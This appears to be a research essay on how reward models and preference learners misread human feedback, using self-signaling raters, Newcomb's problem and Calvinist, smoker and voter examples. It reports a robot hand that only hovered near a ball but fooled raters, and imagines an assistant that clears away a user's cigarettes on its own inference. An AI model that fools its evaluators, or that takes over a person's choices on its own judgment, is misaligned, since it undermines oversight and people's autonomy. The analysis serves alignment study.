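The same problem can affect reward models. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a poem is any good, and a rater compares two answers. The blunt answer explains why it isn't, and the kind answer praises the effort. If the poem were her own, getting the blunt answer would be worth 1 more to her than getting the kind one. But picking the kind answer makes her feel kind, which is worth 2 to her, so she picks the kind one. These numbers are made up, and nobody appears to have measured self-signaling among raters.

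The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts that she would pick the kind answer 27% of the time if she considered only which answer she would rather get. The good feeling raises this to 73%. A reward model trained on many choices like hers will score the kind answer 1 point higher than the blunt one instead of 1 point lower. The error equals the value of the good feeling, and more ratings won't reduce it.

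If only some raters self-signal and the rest share her taste in answers, the error is smaller.

| Raters who self-signal | Votes for the kind answer | Score of the kind answer minus the blunt one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | −1 |
| A quarter | 38% | −0.47 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| All | 73% | 1 |

A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will therefore switch to the kind answer once more than half of the raters self-signal, even though every rater would rather get the blunt one. The reward model will probably also score kind answers higher on other topics, such as a business plan or a rash.

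A rater who wants blunt answers for herself may vote for the kind answer because she thinks most users need encouragement. She is then teaching the system, and the score correctly reflects how she wants it to treat them. Another rater may pick the kind answer because her employer checks her work. To separate these motives, a researcher could tell one group of new raters that no system will learn from their votes, and make another group's votes untraceable. A third group could get both changes. If its raters still picked the kind answer more often than they chose it for their own poems, self-signaling would be a plausible explanation.

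### What raters believe

Recent research on raters has focused on their beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but on video it seemed to be grasping it, so raters approved. An ordinary learner would conclude that the raters like hovering. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the rater thinks happened, so that the learner can attribute the approval to grasping.

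In their model, a person values an AI's behavior according to its features:

value = Σ (strength of the feature) × (worth of the feature to the person)

The person's feedback follows the same formula, but with the strengths they believe the features have. If the learner knows these beliefs, it can infer from the feedback what each feature is worth, though some ambiguity may remain. For example, an evaluator who assumes that a grasped ball is always undamaged might give 10 points to every apparent grasp. The learner can't tell how many of those points are for the grasp and how many are for the lack of damage, which matters if the robot can grasp a ball and crush it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. They also suggest using large AI models to approximate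 those beliefs, but haven't tested this.

Lang and Forré don't discuss self-signaling, but their formula could accommodate it. A designer could add a feature called "approving this makes me feel kind," which affects the rater's feedback but is never part of what the AI does. The learner would estimate the feature's value and leave it out of the scores. This would work only if raters sometimes approved a kind answer without feeling kind for it, perhaps because the instructions required kindness. Otherwise the feeling and the kindness of the answer would always occur together, and the learner couldn't separate their values.

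Raters also have beliefs about how capable the AI will be after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a fast road along a cliff and a slow road away from it. The fast road is better for a skilled driver, but a rater who expects the AI to drive badly should prefer the slow one. To test whether people think this way, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of one crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis included only answers given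 with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

These participants knew that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, so some of them may have chosen clips to teach the system rather than to report which driving they preferred. A rater who thinks the fast clip shows better driving may still pick the cautious one because it would be safer for an unskilled system to imitate. A reward model that didn't account for this would infer that the rater dislikes speed.

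Mistaken beliefs about the environment can also affect people's feedback. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 211 people. Participants first learned how a simple grid world worked, then read instructions meant to change their understanding of it. Their feedback changed accordingly, whether they compared two paths, corrected a path or decided when to switch the robot off. A learner can mistake such a misunderstanding for a preference, as it could with the walker who wrongly believed that a rope closed off the rug.

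Neither experiment addresses self-signaling. Shaheen and colleagues study only false beliefs, and Dandekar and colleagues study beliefs about the AI's ability, which can be true or false. Correcting such beliefs wouldn't change the vote of a rater who picks the kind answer to feel kind, because she already knows which answer she would rather get.

### Would people stop one-boxing?

The forum post about the misread one-boxer ends with a conjecture. Suppose a one-boxer knows that a powerful system is learning what people want, assumes they reason causally, and will later hand out benefits based on what it learns. If the one-boxer takes one box, the system will infer that they dislike money and give them none, so they might take both boxes to show that they like it. The post suggests that such a system could also make people less willing to cooperate with one another.

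With a 90% predictor, evidential reasoning favors one-boxing by $799,000, so a one-boxer should switch to taking both boxes only if showing the system that they want money will later be worth more than that. Teaching the system this way is costly because an accurate predictor will probably foresee the switch and leave the opaque box empty. A causal reasoner already takes both boxes, so they have nothing to change.

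Whether people would cooperate less depends on what they expect the system to infer. In a prisoner's dilemma, a system might interpret cooperation as indifference to money or as concern for the other player. Someone who expects the second interpretation and wants the system to treat them as trustworthy has a reason to cooperate more.

Most of the existing evidence is against the conjecture. In the ultimatum game, people who knew that an AI was learning from their choices gave up money instead of showing that they wanted it. In the 2025 follow-up, they did so even when accepting unfair offers would have paid more both now and later. Klockmann and colleagues also found that people were more generous when they knew they were training a system, but only if they could be harmed themselves, which suggests that self-interest does sometimes affect how people train a system. The stakes in the ultimatum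 game were a few cents, while the conjecture concerns a system that controls much more than a person could win from the boxes.

Naito and Shirado found that people one-box more often when they think an AI has predicted their choice, but their AI wasn't learning what people wanted in order to give it to them later. To test the effect of such learning directly, researchers could tell some participants that a program will also study their choice and pay a bonus to those who seem to want money. If the sure box holds $1, the other may hold $3 and the predictor is 90% accurate, evidential reasoners expect $1.40 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing. Those who expect the program to take one-boxing as a sign that they don't want money should start taking both boxes once the bonus exceeds $1.40.

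## Which of these motives count as preferences

A learner could understand exactly how a person reasons and still not know what to do for them. Suppose it knows why three people act as they do. A Calvinist works every evening, though he would enjoy a rest, because idleness would be a sign that he is damned. A smoker refuses a cigarette she would enjoy because refusing is a sign that she has quit for good. A voter gives up $10 worth of time because voting is a sign that more like-minded people will vote. An assistant that plans their evenings, does their shopping and arranges their transport must decide whether to serve these motives. Behavior alone can't settle that, so the assistant's designer needs a normative assumption.

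### Discounting the news

The causal view holds that an act is worth doing only for what it brings about. The Calvinist's work can't bring about his salvation, so salvation gives him no reason to work. A learner should therefore treat the Calvinist's wish for a sign that he is saved as a mistake and serve what he would want without it, which includes more rest.

Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, supports this view with an example adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In California, people leave their sprinklers off in winter, when it rains, and turn them on in summer, when it is dry. A bush has a 5/6 chance of flowering with rain alone and a 1/6 chance with a sprinkler alone. It always flowers with both and never with neither. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer that it is summer and that the bush's chance of flowering is about 1/6, compared with about 5/6 for someone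 who sees the sprinkler off. But turning the sprinkler on raises the chance by 1/6 in either season.

Sin corresponds to the sprinkler, salvation to the rain, and being among God's chosen to winter. Observing himself sin lowers the Calvinist's expected utility by 2/3, but deciding to sin raises it by 1/6 whether or not God has chosen him. Bovens accepts that Prelec's model may describe how people behave, but concludes that sinning is the only rational choice in this simple case, as is smoking the cigarette. The conclusion is hard to reject for gardens, since nobody would want a gardening system to leave the sprinkler off because an idle sprinkler is a sign of rain.

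Bovens adds that real choices have more effects than this. One cigarette may weaken the smoker's resolve, making later smoking more likely. A Calvinist tends to infer from his own conduct whether he is saved, which affects his peace of mind. Once the model includes such effects, abstaining can be rational by causal standards. With the numbers above, the Calvinist should abstain if the peace of mind he would lose by sinning is worth more than 1/6.

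This makes the causal view harder to apply. The Calvinist's work doesn't affect his salvation, but it causes his relief, so a learner that subtracted the whole motive would also subtract a real benefit.

### Crediting the reasoning

On the evidential view, the Calvinist has the ordinary goal of being saved. Given his beliefs, he is more likely to be saved if he works than if he rests. If the right act is the one that leaves him with the best expectations, he hasn't made a mistake. The learner should record that he wants salvation, and need not add a taste for work. This view has the advantage of attributing goals that people would recognize, such as the smoker's desire to have quit and the voter's desire to win.

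Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, recalls an objection from the article that introduced Newcomb's problem. Suppose the same genes dispose people to a disease and to a certain career. Avoiding the career would be good news, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the disease. An evidentialist can reply that people who feel drawn to the career already have the bad news, so they learn nothing more by avoiding it. But this reply also applies to a Calvinist who feels tempted to rest. If the temptation is the sign, resisting it is no longer good news, and he has no evidential reason to work.

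Nozick came to think that causal and evidential reasons both have legitimate force. He suggests that few people who take both boxes would still do so if the sure box held only $1, and that few who take one box would leave $900,000 in the other. So he proposes valuing an act by a weighted sum of its causal and evidential values. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, evidential reasoning alone favors one-boxing until the sure box holds $980,000. If the weights add up to 1 and the evidential weight is w, a person should switch to taking both boxes when the sure box holds w × $980,000. Someone who switches at $98,000 therefore gives evidential value a weight of 0.1.

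A learner could estimate a person's weights from this threshold, which follows from Nozick's formula. But the estimate would describe how the person chooses, not how an assistant should choose for them. Nozick has no theory of what the weights should be.

### Valuing the news or the symbol

The third view is that the news, or what the act stands for, is part of what the person wants. People can value anything, including a belief about themselves, and refusing the cigarette gives the smoker something she values. Prelec and Bodner describe diagnostic utility this way, as "just another source of pleasure" to balance against the rest.

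An act can have what Nozick calls symbolic utility without giving the person any news. The act can stand for something larger, and the person gives it some of the value of what it stands for. Someone who adopts the rule "never smoke another cigarette" makes this cigarette stand for all of them. An act can also stand for being a certain kind of person. If the smoker already knew for certain that she would never smoke again, she would learn nothing more by refusing the cigarette, but refusing might still stand for the life she wants.

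Symbolic utility doesn't fit easily into an ordinary reward function. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal needn't have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and what an act symbolizes can depend on which alternatives the person turned down. *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008) also argues that symbolic utility can't be reduced to expected utility. Nozick would measure ordinary utilities in situations where acts are connected to outcomes only causally, then add symbolic utility as a separate term.

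The best argument for this view is that symbolic acts make up much of ordinary life. People don't usually think a romantic gesture is a mistake just because it has little effect. Nozick asks why causing something should be so much better than symbolizing it that symbolizing it counts for nothing.

But some symbolic acts are very harmful, as Nozick acknowledges with the example of compulsive hand-washing. He thinks a rational person would look for another act that means almost as much and does less harm. Avoiding bad news can be harmful too. Prelec and Bodner describe someone who hesitates to join a dating service because joining would be a sign of personal failure. An assistant that simply served this motive would help the person avoid the service and stay single.

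Another objection applies only to valuing the news. If only the pleasure of believing the news matters, false news is as good as true news, and the assistant could satisfy the Calvinist by falsely telling him that it had found proof of his salvation. Nozick accepts that a happy belief can be a consequence worth having, but warns against treating the happiness as a reason to hold the belief.

### What an assistant would do

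The table assumes that the assistant adopts one view completely and finds no other motives.

| | Discount the news | Credit the reasoning | Value the news or the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvinist | Encourages him to rest | Lets him decide, then helps him work | Lets him decide, but looks for a less tiring sign of grace |
| Smoker | Offers the cigarette if its pleasure outweighs its harm | Lets her decide, then helps her refuse | Makes sure that refusing remains her own choice |
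| Voter | Advises staying home | Lets the voter decide, then arranges a ride | Arranges a ride, even once the voter knows the turnout if voting has symbolic value |

An assistant that accepts the reasoning has to be careful about giving advice, because if the Calvinist works only because the assistant told him to, his work is evidence that he follows advice and little evidence about whether God chose him.

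The voter is the easiest of the three to misjudge. Neal argues that staying home is right under the assumptions commonly made about voting, but adds that these assumptions rule out most people's motives. An assistant that discounts a vote as evidence of how others will vote should therefore check, before advising someone to stay home, whether that person cares about other people and whether they falsely believe that one vote causes many others.

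Symbolic value probably isn't the whole explanation either. Prelec and Bodner point out that few people would stand in line for hours to vote at a broken polling booth, although a vote that nobody counts may not symbolize much.

The number of people an assistant advises can also matter. If it advises 50,000 supporters of the same candidate, its advice could cause 50,000 votes. Even causal reasoning might then favor telling them to vote, if the chance of changing the result is worth the time they would all spend voting.

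A more detailed record of what people want would help the assistant, but it would still have to choose which view to adopt. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) objects that the utility functions used in IRL rank outcomes without showing why a person values them. Someone who gets a flu shot, for example, usually values being vaccinated only as a way to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about.

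The designer still has to choose how the program calculates that difference, and the preferences it infers for the Calvinist depend on the choice. De Font-Reaulx recommends treating the outcome as an intervention, which rules out any inference about its causes. Work then makes no difference to the chance of salvation, so the program has to record that the Calvinist values work for itself or for some other effect. If the program used ordinary conditional probabilities instead, the value of work would come from salvation, as the evidential view requires.

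### An assistant that removes the choice

Suppose the assistant assumes that the smoker reasons causally, and it often sees her refuse cigarettes. It infers that she dislikes them, so it clears them out of the house. It estimates that she loses nothing by this and is protected from lapses. But not smoking is then no longer her free choice, so it gives her no good news.

With Prelec's numbers (1 for a quitter's cigarette, 3 for a lifer's and 2 for good news) and even starting odds, a self-image that stays uncertain is worth 1. The total utilities are then

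| | She chooses freely | She has no cigarettes | She has no choice but to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lifer | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Removing the cigarettes makes both types worse off. The quitter loses the good news she would have got by refusing, and the lifer loses a cigarette she valued more than staying in doubt. The last column shows the problem with the opposite policy. An assistant that maximized average total utility would leave a person no choice but to smoke, because she would then get the pleasure without the bad news, but hardly anyone trying to quit would want that.

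How much the quitter has lost depends on which view is right. On the causal view, she has lost nothing, because she wasn't going to smoke. On the evidential view, she wanted to have quit, and the assistant has removed evidence that she quit without changing whether she did. The assistant has destroyed what she wanted only if the news or the symbol is valuable in itself.

Rewriting the reward function doesn't solve the problem. If it rewards the state of not smoking, the assistant will remove the cigarettes. If it rewards the act of refusing one, the assistant will offer her cigarettes all day so that she can refuse them. In the example, she already learns from one refusal that she is a quitter, so she would learn nothing more from the others.

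It would be better to let her ask the assistant to take the cigarettes away. If she asks while she craves one, she gives up the same pleasure as she would by refusing it, so the request is equally good news. Like any resolution made in advance, a request made days earlier is weaker evidence, because a lifer might make it too.

The other two people could lose their evidence in the same way. An assistant that blocked every amusement would keep the Calvinist at work, but his work would no longer be a sign of grace. One that cast the voter's ballot automatically would still add a vote, but the voter would learn nothing from it about like-minded people.

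### Would people keep these motives if they understood them?

An assistant could explain a motive to the person and serve it only if they still wanted to act on it. Nozick thinks many undesirable symbolic meanings would fail this test, because people who knew where the meanings came from wouldn't want to act on them. Others, such as the meaning of a romantic gesture, would pass.

The Calvinist might pass too, since his religion already teaches that work can't earn salvation. So might philosophers who one-box, because they know the causal argument well. But a causal theorist would say that their reasoning is still mistaken, even if they endorse it. Their endorsement gives an assistant a reason to respect the motive, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

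The test is also difficult in practice because an explanation can weaken the signal. Nozick observes that people find it hard to do something openly for the sake of their self-image without reducing the effect. Precise feedback had a similar effect in the experiments by Sloman and colleagues. But people who allow for their own motives may still signal to avoid bad news.

Both outcomes are possible for the lifer in the earlier example, where the cigarette causes a cough and smoking it is worth 1 to her. At first she takes her own acts at face value, so refusing convinces her that she has quit. Then someone explains the motive, and she begins to allow for it, starting from even odds that she has quit. If the news that she has quit is worth 3 to her, she still refuses every time, but refusing no longer reassures her. If it is worth 1.5, she refuses only half the time.

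Neither result shows whether she endorses the motive. When good news is worth 3, she keeps refusing because she fears the bad news. When it is worth 1.5, she smokes more often because refusing is now weaker evidence, though she may care as much as ever about having quit. In both cases the explanation corrected a false belief, but it also took away a comfort she may have valued.

If the assistant asks her directly whether she wants to keep the motive, her answer can be a signal too. Refusing cigarettes for health sounds better than refusing them for reassurance. Nozick describes resisting temptation by considering what you would recommend to someone you care about, which might help here. The assistant could ask her what it should do for a friend with the same motive. Her answer would reveal less about her own future smoking, although she might still choose the one that sounds best.

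Nozick also suggests a test that doesn't require explaining the motive. A person should often resist a temptation if, most of the time, including afterward, they prefer to resist it. An assistant could check whether the smoker is usually glad that she refused. But some compulsions last for years, so constant hand-washing could also pass this test, and Nozick doesn't regard it as conclusive.

An AI could also serve what people would want if their beliefs were accurate. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they wrongly think it is harmless, and leaves the question open. With the smoker, the AI at least knows which belief to correct, but it can't check whether God has chosen the Calvinist or whether hard work is a sign of being chosen.

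Prelec proposes that an analyst explain what each act would reveal and leave the decision to the person. The analyst would tell the smoker that she will smoke this cigarette if and only if she is going to smoke forever. In one apparent exception, when a single lapse would do too much damage to her self-image, the analyst would simply tell her to stop deliberating and do the right thing, which is bad advice if the wish for good news is a mistake.

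In Prelec's example, an assistant that doesn't know which view is correct has a clear reason to leave the choice open, because doing so is at least as good as removing the cigarettes on all three views. But the example assumes that this cigarette has no effect on later smoking. If removing the cigarettes would help her quit, the benefit to her health could easily be worth more than the good news.
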